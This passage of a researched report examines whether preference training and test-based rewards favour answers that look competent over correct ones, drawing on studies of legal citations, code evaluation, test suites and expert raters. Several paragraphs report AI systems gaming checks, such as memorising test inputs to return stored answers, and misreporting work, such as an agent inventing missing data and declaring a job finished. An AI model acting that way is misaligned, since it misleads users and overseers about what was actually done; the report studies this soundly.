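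The records probably undercount misdescriptions of real cases in particular, because an opponent can expose an invented case with a single search but has to read a real one to spot the error. Such errors do turn up when someone checks. For a UK immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones.

### Whether preference training caused any of this

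None of these findings can show that preference training caused the errors or produced the answers the professors liked. The tutoring studies tested finished models, and the commercial tools add a search step that can fail on its own. Many entries in Charlotin's database don't identify the AI tool, let alone how its developer trained it. A model trained only to continue text can also invent a case and cite it in the correct format, because legal writing is full of citations in that format. The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which reward guessing over admitting ignorance, could encourage the same behaviour without any rater.

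A comparison of legal answers before and after preference training would need to check separately whether each citation exists and whether it supports the claim, because training could affect the two differently. Raters who recognise or look up case names would strongly favour answers that cite real cases, so training should make invented cases rarer. If the same raters don't read the decisions, they would hardly reward accurate descriptions of them, and answers would still misdescribe real cases.

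Salinas and colleagues suggest that law schools could use professors' choices to adjust AI tutors, with a method similar to RLHF or DPO. Judging by the style analysis, a reward model fitted to those choices would score longer answers higher but give little or no bonus for a confident tone or extra citations. It would penalise a false account of *Hamer* only if the professors noticed the mistake while choosing.

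## What tests and developers find when they check code

Anyone can run code to see what it does, so checking it, unlike checking a legal answer, doesn't depend on the reader's alertness. Researchers can therefore compare programmers' opinions of an answer with whether it works. Programmers who can run code tend to favour working answers, but they still miss many errors, and so do the automated tests that might replace their judgment.

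### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Two of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other online sources. They found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%.

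Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, which a computer reports at once, while 48% were in logic and 39% involved misusing or inventing a function or library. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT scored 13% higher than people on an index of confident, influential language and used 10% fewer tentative words.

The user study had only twelve programmers, eleven of them students. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones. They could search the web and run the code, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. Across 56 comparisons, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.8% of the time, and 77.3% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39.3% of the time.

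Any preference for wrong answers was weaker than the 77.3% figure suggests, because ChatGPT answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly. If correctness had made no difference to participants' choices, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. The difference is about three answers. Also, 34.8% of 56 is 19.5, which isn't a whole number of answers, so the researchers presumably split a tie or averaged across participants.

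Overall, the participants favoured correctness. They chose the human answer almost twice as often as ChatGPT's, and rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They rated the two about equally comprehensive. Still, seven of the twelve said that logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had led them to believe a wrong answer. Those who knew a topic better were not significantly better at catching errors, though a study this small could have detected only a large difference.

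The 52% error rate comes from a model that is now several generations old. Lu, Pan and colleagues wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) that benchmarks had already established that models can write correct code, and that the open question was whether they write good code. The share of errors that readers miss may not have fallen along with the error rate. If newer models no longer make the obvious mistakes, the ones that remain should be harder to spot.

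### What changes when voters can run the program

Kabir's participants had to copy code into another program to try it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public voting site that runs the code for its visitors. A visitor asks for a program, two unnamed models write one each, and the site shows them running side by side once both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can click and type in the programs or edit the code before choosing A, B, a tie or "both bad". Over five months, the researchers collected 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run.

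The researchers did not ask the same people to vote both with and without running the code, so the study can't show how much running it improves human judgment. They made this comparison only with AI judges, which had to predict whether the voter had chosen A, B or neither. The table shows how often four of the fifteen judges predicted the vote correctly.

| AI judge | Shown the code only | Shown the code and its results |
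|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen judges improved when they saw the programs' results, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The other two, both InternVL3 models, got worse. Most judges should do better with the results, since the voters had seen them too, but the improvement shows that the votes depended on what the programs did and that the judges could not work this out from the code alone.

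The votes also agreed well with expert opinion. Two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 of the comparisons and made their own choices, taking up to ten minutes on each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). But the original voters included 15 volunteers with programming experience, so this did not compare experts with lay people.

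People who run a program don't necessarily test it thoroughly. In 72% of the recorded sessions, users interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less. Web design was the most common request, at 36%, and games made up another 16%. In half a minute, a voter can see whether an online shop looks right and its buttons respond, but probably not whether it charges the correct sales tax on an order shipped abroad. Seeing the program run gives voters better evidence than seeing only the code, but that evidence is still incomplete.

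### Working code and requested style

A programmer may also prefer one working program to another for good reasons. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, first released in 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, tried to separate two of these reasons. They wrote 30 instructions about matters such as line length, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. They added five instructions to each problem in two standard benchmarks, one of everyday programming tasks and one of contest problems, and tested 31 models. They then combined each model's two scores:

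combined score = α × instructions followed + (1 − α) × problems solved

They looked for the α at which this score best matched the models' ratings on the coding section of LMArena, which draws on more than 800,000 votes. For everyday tasks, the best α was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores and ratings themselves, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. Instruction-following alone predicted the ranking better than test results did on everyday tasks, but worse on contest problems.

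The best mixture had to do at least as well as either score alone, because α could be 0 or 1, but the researchers report that it did clearly better. However, the study compares whole models, and LMArena's voters had not seen these instructions or test results. A model that follows instructions well may be popular for some other reason. The study therefore can't show how often a voter chose a well-formatted program that didn't work over a plain one that did.

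Following style instructions can make a model's code less correct, though it isn't apparent competence if the user asked for that style. Adding five instructions, none of which concerned what the program should do, reduced the number of problems solved by about 6% on average. Some leading models lost considerably more. On contest problems, o4-mini solved 81% without instructions and about 68% after revising its code to meet five instructions given one at a time.

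### Where AI judges depart from developers

If developers use AI judges to supply preferences about code, the judges' priorities enter the training data. Mittal, Shar and colleagues compared the choices of 13 AI judges with developers' real choices in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026). They used about 500 of the developers' choices from each of three settings: completing code as the developer types, editing a highlighted passage, and answering questions in a chat.

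The best judges matched the developers' choices 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, where guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude pairs on which a judge picked a different answer when the researchers swapped the order. Human annotators also found the choices hard to predict. On 30 examples from each setting, their majority view matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits.

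To find out what drove the differences, the researchers had a language model mark which answer in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity and robustness. They then estimated how much weight the developers and each judge gave each quality. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was functional and logical, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

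Mittal and colleagues call these differences misalignment, but they measure it against the developer's choice, not whether the code works. A judge that gives more weight to working code than developers do might be a better source of training data, at least for correctness. But a model assigned the "functional" mark by reading the code, which nobody ran, so the mark may reflect how functional the code looked.

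The chat result also limits how far the earlier findings about length apply. Participants in the PRISM study favored longer answers, but most of the answers they saw were short. Half of the coding answers here had more than 5,000 characters, and a developer who wants to get back to work may not want to read another paragraph of explanation. An AI judge that rewards such explanations could train a model into a habit that developers dislike.

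### Separating taste from error

Programmers can disagree about which program is better even when both work. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in comments, complexity, modularity (how the program divides into parts) or readability. They intended both programs in each pair to work. They hired 73 experts with computer science degrees and had three rate each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

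Two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points, compared with 1.94 if they had picked numbers from the scale at random. When they rated the number of comments in a program, the average difference was 1.93, so one expert's rating was almost no help in predicting another's. A developer who treated one expert's choice as the right answer would be training the model on that person's taste.

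In one of the study's examples, two functions calculate Fibonacci numbers in the same way, but one has many more comments. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. Both functions have the same bug. They report negative inputs as incorrect but crash when the input is zero. The experts had no reason to mention this, because the researchers asked only which version they preferred.

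Complexity is harder to classify. A program that compares every record with every other takes about 10,000 steps for 100 records and finishes instantly. For 10 million records, it takes 100 trillion steps, or more than a day at a billion steps a second. The simpler but slower version is reasonable for 100 records but a serious mistake for 10 million. A rater who isn't told how much data the program will handle has to guess which case applies.

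### What a test suite leaves out

Passing tests is a firmer standard than an expert's preference, but it depends on which tests someone wrote. This Python function is supposed to return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the middle value of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

A function meant to find the median correctly returns 5 for the list [5] and 2 for [3, 1, 2]. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the median is 2.5, because the function should average the two middle values when a list has an even number of them. The code is short and clearly named, and it has a description, so little about it looks suspicious. To catch the error, a rater, or an AI critic helping the rater, would have to think of trying an even number of values. The programming model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues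 learned from a reward based on just two tests per problem, which would have given this function full marks if the tests were [5] and [3, 1, 2].

A third test would catch the error, but it can miss other faults. Suppose a corrected version sorts the original list instead of making a sorted copy. It returns the right median every time, so it passes all three tests, but it changes the order of the list for the rest of the program. If the numbers were monthly sales in date order, a chart drawn from the list afterwards would put sales in the wrong months.

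Tests can miss security flaws because the flaws appear only when someone tries to trigger them. A login function that pastes the username straight into a database command works for every ordinary name, but an attacker can enter a username that contains a command and read other people's records. Tests can also miss code that is hard to maintain, because the problem may not show up until the software changes. If a model copies a tax rule into six places, every test passes today, but the program calculates some taxes incorrectly when the rate rises and a developer updates only five of the copies.

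Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says that the tests in open-source projects often check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that is just as good. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found this problem in many of the tests it audited from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A reward based on such tests would teach a model to guess what the original programmer did as well as to solve the problem.

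### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

The maintainers of a software project decide which changes to merge and look after the code afterwards. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI agents. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't do what it was meant to, broke other code or was poorly written.

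The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the AI agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. In those cases, the code had passed the tests even though a knowledgeable reader could see it was wrong. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR did not let them revise their work after feedback, which human contributors can normally do. The study is therefore good evidence that test results overstated the code's quality, but its rejection rate should not be applied to the agents of late 2026.

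Records of real contributions give a more mixed picture:

- *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined changes by AI agents to build code, the instructions for assembling software from its parts. Developers merged 238 of 387 (61.4%), usually as soon as the automated checks had passed and without editing them.
- *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes proposed by five coding agents. Developers merged many, but left a substantial share open or closed them without merging, often because they failed tests or were incomplete. Others stalled because of timing or the project's workflow.
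- *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looks at contributions that maintainers had marked as AI-generated and unwelcome. Their reasons included incorrect fixes and too little checking, but some maintainers objected to AI code on principle, and most gave no reason at all.

All of these decisions are imperfect measures of correctness. A developer who merges a change as soon as the checks pass is mostly relying on the test results, and a maintainer who rejects one because it looks AI-generated may be rejecting good code. METR's reviews are more informative because the maintainers had to give a reason related to the code.

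Newer benchmarks try to combine tests with maintainers' standards. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades each change with tests that the agent can't see and a rubric written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The rubric covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 of the benchmark, the best in its comparison. The benchmark uses difficult problems, so this score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work.

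### Whether verifiable rewards remove the problem

A reward based on tests, like other correctness rewards, gives no credit for polish, but it can't distinguish a correct program from one with a fault the tests don't detect. Suppose a model starts with the mixture below and is trained until it writes only programs that pass.

| Program | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 60% |
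| Wrong, but passes the tests | 20% | 40% |
| Fails the tests | 50% | 0% |

In the ideal solution described in the theory section, training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so there are still three correct programs for every two faulty ones that pass. The model becomes twice as accurate, but all of its remaining errors now pass the tests, compared with 29% before. If better tests caught three quarters of these faulty programs, about 86% of the programs after training would be correct.

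This calculation assumes that the model only chooses among programs it could already write. With longer training, the model may also learn new ways to pass the tests, such as recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. If developers add a preference reward to make the code pleasant to read, it will rank the passing programs partly by appearance, which helps only if good-looking programs have fewer hidden faults.

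Zhong and colleagues argue that rewards based only on tests steer models towards an incomplete idea of quality. They suggest adding their automatic style checks as rewards, but their study did not train a model this way. A model could over-optimise for such checks, because a program can count the branches in a function but can't determine whether the next reader will understand it.

Developers can use test results to reward each passing program directly, or they can pair a passing program with a failing one and train on the pair with DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the second method can go wrong. Suppose a model gives a passing program a probability of 30%, a failing one 20%, and a third program outside the training data 50%. The DPO loss falls to zero once the failing program's probability reaches zero, provided the passing program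 keeps some probability. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly by lowering the passing program to 20% and raising the third program to 80%, even if the third program is wrong.

The drift penalty gives little protection here. A finite score gap can represent a three-to-one human majority, but a passing program beats a failing one in every test-based comparison, and no finite gap can represent a 100% preference. The example shows only what DPO allows, but in experiments with small coding models, Yin and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both the passing and the failing programs in the training data. For correctness, they recommend simply training the model to imitate programs that pass.

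Users of coding agents also rely on the agent's account of what it did, which tests of the code can't check. An agent might find that a data file is missing, invent sample data so that the program runs, and report that the job is finished. The code passes its tests, but the figures it produces are fictitious. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles such as a missing file, but that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

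The comparison doesn't show whether verifiable rewards, preference training or something else caused the omissions, but they resemble the hidden failures that Lang and colleagues described. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. To discourage them in training, developers would have to reward accurate reports as well as working code, and check each report against a record of what the agent did.

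## Whether expert raters give better training signals than other raters

When no test suite can check an answer, developers who want more reliable judgments need better raters. Experts judge answers differently from crowdworkers, and some reward models trained partly on specialists' choices have become better at recognising correct answers. But no published experiment appears to have trained models on experts' and non-experts' judgments of the same answers and compared how often the models were right.

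### What "more expert annotation" can mean

A developer who asks for more expert annotation may want better-qualified raters, more raters per answer, more time for each answer, or access to sources. These are poor substitutes for one another. In the enoxaparin example, a pharmacist would know to ask about the patient's kidneys, but nine lay raters probably would not, and an extra hour would help them only if they knew what to look up. A pharmacist without the drug's label might know that the dose needs adjusting but not remember by how much.

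Projects differ on several of these points, which makes their results hard to compare. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), researchers told crowdworkers to use only the information in the rating tool. The researchers also picked raters who tended to agree with them, which selects for careful raters but also for raters who share the researchers' blind spots. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, required degrees or work experience for some subjects and let raters search the web. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

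How long a rater spends is an unreliable sign of care. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the same 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. Two 450-word stories take 216 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so the fastest rater must have skimmed or read at twice that speed. The researchers kept one very fast rater's data because that person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace.

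### Why more raters may not help

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, judge an answer independently. Each spots its error with probability p, and the majority decides. The chance that the majority spots the error is:

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n.

| Chance that one rater spots the error | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
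|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Coyne argues that such reasoning can justify a majority vote when raters supply evidence about facts. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors, so a larger crowd might have missed even more.

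A majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single rater, even when raters catch most errors on average. Suppose every rater spots the same half of all errors and has an independent 40% chance of spotting each of the others. On average, one rater then catches 70% of errors, a majority of three catches 68%, and a majority of nine catches 63%.

Developers could instead reject an answer if any rater objects. With p at 40%, three raters would catch 78% of errors and nine would catch 99%. But if each rater also objected to 10% of sound answers, nine raters would reject 61% of them. Training on every vote instead of the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem either. If 40% of raters prefer the right answer, more votes only give a more precise estimate of that 40%.

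Taking a majority vote cancels out random carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If careful raters are right 80% of the time and η is 0.5, each rater is right 65% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 83% of the time.

Averaging over more raters does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which raters make 20% of their judgments under conditions that raise their preference for one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, so the overall preference rises by three points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Ideal training with β at 0.1 would turn that into 77 to 23.

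Shared conditions also reduce how much a developer can learn from a large workforce. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, so together the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same texts

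SummEval, a benchmark for summaries, has separate ratings from experts and crowdworkers, and the two sets are almost uncorrelated. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowd's. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI judge did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowd's varied mainly with the article being summarized.

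That difference matters because preference training compares answers to the same prompt. A crowdworker's opinion of the article affects both summaries' ratings equally and cancels out, which leaves little information for training a reward model to tell which summary is better.

Combining the crowd's ratings doesn't bring them close to the experts' either. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the crowd's median rating agreed with experts much less than two AI judges did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied by criterion. On fluency, both the crowd and the AI judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

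Crowdworkers can also err in the same direction. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. This bias would distort pairwise preferences only if it raised the scores of some kinds of reply more than others.

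These comparisons treat the experts' judgments as correct, so they can show that the groups differ but not that the experts are right. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the judgments of trained in-house staff and outside raters on the same 209 pairs of answers. On 85 pairs chosen mainly because the groups disagreed, an AI judge agreed with the in-house staff 64% of the time and with the outside raters 44% of the time. But the AI judge may have been wrong, and the in-house "experts" were well-educated employees trained in annotation, not specialists in each subject.

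Evidence from medicine is closer to a test of correctness. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) reports a strong link between raters' expertise and the quality of their labels when they marked up information in medical documents. Experts took about 16 minutes per document and non-experts about 19, so the experts' advantage didn't come from spending longer. However, the two groups worked on different documents, and the experts may have had easier ones.

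### What reward models gained from specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* is the largest test of specialist raters in preference training covered here. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of more than 6,400. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the data. They tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mainly measure whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones. RM-Bench's "hard" score covers pairs in which the worse answer is longer or has more formatting.

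| Training data | Extra requirement for raters | Comparisons | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and maths (STEM) | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | Software engineering work | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | Language fluency | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code | Varies | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

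The best scores, 82.4% and 73.7%, were about ten points above the previous records. The same Llama model trained on the best earlier dataset reached 77.3% and 68.6%, so about five points of the gain came from the new data. Not all of that is due to expertise, because the new dataset is also larger and has more varied and difficult prompts.

Training on the STEM specialists' comparisons produced about the same overall scores as training on almost four times as many general comparisons. Each specialist comparison may therefore have been more useful, but the two groups judged different questions. The best RM-Bench score came from training on comparisons by raters whose extra qualification was fluency in a language, not knowledge of a subject.

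The programmers' data gave the most worrying results. A reward model trained only on that data scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the better answer also had the stylistic advantage, and 52.2% when the worse answer had it. On JudgeBench's coding problems it scored 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general data, a difference of two problems out of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had told the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Even qualified raters, if they follow such instructions, can produce data that trains a reward model to score answers partly on presentation.

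The researchers then used two of these reward models to train a language model. The one trained on general, STEM and code data raised the language model's score on Arena Hard, a chatbot benchmark, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual one raised it only to 69.8, although answer length affected its judgments less. When the researchers lengthened only the wrong answer, the first reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. AI judges score Arena Hard and may also favor longer answers, so the higher score doesn't show that the answers were more often correct.

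In medicine, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 preference examples in which physicians checked and refined written criteria. A model trained with their method scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek R1 and o3. The researchers changed the form of the feedback as well as its source, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

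### The training experiment that is missing

In the missing experiment, researchers would have experts and non-experts choose between the same answers, then train one copy of a model on the experts' choices and another on the non-experts'. New readers would then judge wrong answers from both copies, to show whether either copy's mistakes had become harder to spot.

The closest available experiment is *Users as Annotators* (2025), which generated about 20,000 preferences from 400 simulated users, some of them inattentive. It trained models with DPO on these preferences before and after filtering for attentive users. Filtering generally helped, but in one setup it raised scores on tests of knowledge and maths by a point or less. Attention also differs from expertise, since an attentive rater may still not know the right dose of a drug.

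Having people judge the wrong answers matters because expert raters could make a model more accurate without making its errors easier to see. In the theory section's example of a model whose polished answers were usually wrong, ideal training reduced accuracy from 50% to 38%. If experts liked polish just as much but chose a correct answer over an equally polished wrong one 68% of the time instead of 56%, accuracy would rise to 63%. In both cases, 97% of the remaining wrong answers would be polished.

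### How far experts agree with one another

HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions on 29,511 cases in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most cases had only two judges, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not overwhelmingly so.

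Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers could not tell how often physicians would contradict themselves. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time.

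Missing information seems to cause more disagreement among physicians than medical uncertainty does. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out context, 13.4% of cases in which only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that disagreements often concerned plausible answers that omitted safety details, such as when to seek emergency care. Omissions of this kind caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

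The professionals in *GDPval* came from 44 occupations and had at least four years' experience. They compared AI models' work with a human professional's, and agreed with one another 71% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. If there is a right choice in every pair and each grader independently finds it with probability q, then, ignoring ties:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

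If two graders independently pick the better of two answers with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.71 therefore fits either q = 0.82 or q = 0.18, because graders who are wrong 82% of the time agree as often as graders who are right 82% of the time. Agreement alone can't establish that experts are accurate.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals. The researchers' preferences initially matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is about chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement with researchers outside the pair was no better overall, at 49%, but it was 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, on which agreement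 was about 77%.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts' agreement was 0.80 on how soothing a reply was but only 0.40 on endorsement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. Raters in *MKA* (2026) agreed 99.8% of the time when they checked objective requirements such as a computed value.

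### What disagreement does to a training signal

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair of answers that divides raters evenly should have a reward gap of zero, so training would not favour either answer. That is sensible if the experts are divided because both answers are good. However, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One likely reason is that developers often record only the majority verdict, which makes a two-to-one vote look the same as a unanimous one. The language model then learns to favour one answer firmly even though experts dispute the question.

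The right response to disagreement between experts depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. More time or better sources could correct many of the mistakes, but not the differences in values. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement, not just treat it as an error to remove.

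Filtering out disagreement can also remove the raters who were right. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the rest. If two of five raters had checked the enoxaparin dose and the other three had preferred the polished but dangerous answer, the dataset would record unanimous support for that answer. The filter also helps explain the dataset's very high agreement score of 0.89, which is therefore a poor measure of how often the raters originally agreed.

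### Whether experts are worth the cost

Experts can notice errors that other people cannot see. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. One checked whether it had used the correct sections of the paper. Another noticed that an answer combined two states that cannot occur together, a mistake that a lay reader would probably miss. Most also preferred being told that the system lacked information to getting an unreliable answer, so their feedback could counteract reward models' penalty on hedging.

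*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often judge better than non-experts, and that only the best human judgments can therefore improve them further. Such judgments are expensive. Researchers offered experts $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of reward models for images and text. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would cost $7.5 million if three experts each spent an hour on every comparison.

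Developers sometimes avoid this expense by treating existing expert-written answers as the preferred ones. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes this as common practice for medical models trained with DPO. It reports that models learn to recognise the preferred answers by their style, so they get better at predicting preferences while their clinical accuracy stalls. A model can learn to rely on style even when every label is correct, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not fix this.

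Some developers instead try to help non-experts reach the judgments that experts would make. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) calls this "sandwiching" and suggests, for example, having AI critics point out flaws to the rater. If this worked, developers could use a few expert judgments to check the method rather than paying experts for every comparison.

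Paying for expert raters can be a waste if they work too quickly. In a trial run of the study by Salinas and colleagues, contracts professors took about 45 seconds per choice. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, including time for written comments. Misreading was still a common cause of disagreement.

An expert may also know too little about a neighbouring specialty. Nyarko thought a company charter looked fine, but a colleague rejected it. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more on cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, and because physicians can agree and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues recommend matching researchers to narrower areas of expertise.

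Experts also value good presentation. *MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had asked models their own medical questions. When they explained their choices, the clinicians mentioned depth, detail and clarity more often than accuracy. But the ranking of models hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, so length and formatting did not determine which models won. Clinicians may also have had no reason to mention accuracy if both answers were right, as with many of the tied scores in the study by Elhassan and colleagues.

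Claude Opus 4.1 was the most successful model in *GDPval* and stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it extra instructions to check its work and layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The preference for good layout is partly reasonable, because a client needs a readable report. But a reward model trained on such choices would learn that appearance can outweigh some errors.

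### Fatigue and working conditions

Long sessions may make any rater less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. They gave the same label an average of 1.4–1.5 times in a row in the first batch, and 1.7–1.9 times in the sixth and seventh. Two of them produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. They seem to have been paying less attention, but runs would also lengthen if the later texts were more alike. The study covered only three people doing a simpler task than rating legal or medical answers, so it can't show how quickly a doctor or lawyer would tire.

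Evidence about harsher working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of repeated exposure to violent material, high daily quotas, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Preference raters could be affected if they also do safety work or if the answers they compare concern abuse or self-harm. Public sources rarely show how much the two workforces overlap. Developers could look for an effect by checking whether raters' choices change during a session or after a series of distressing prompts. They would need records of who judged what and when, which public datasets often lack.

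## Whether changing how experts give feedback helps more than adding experts

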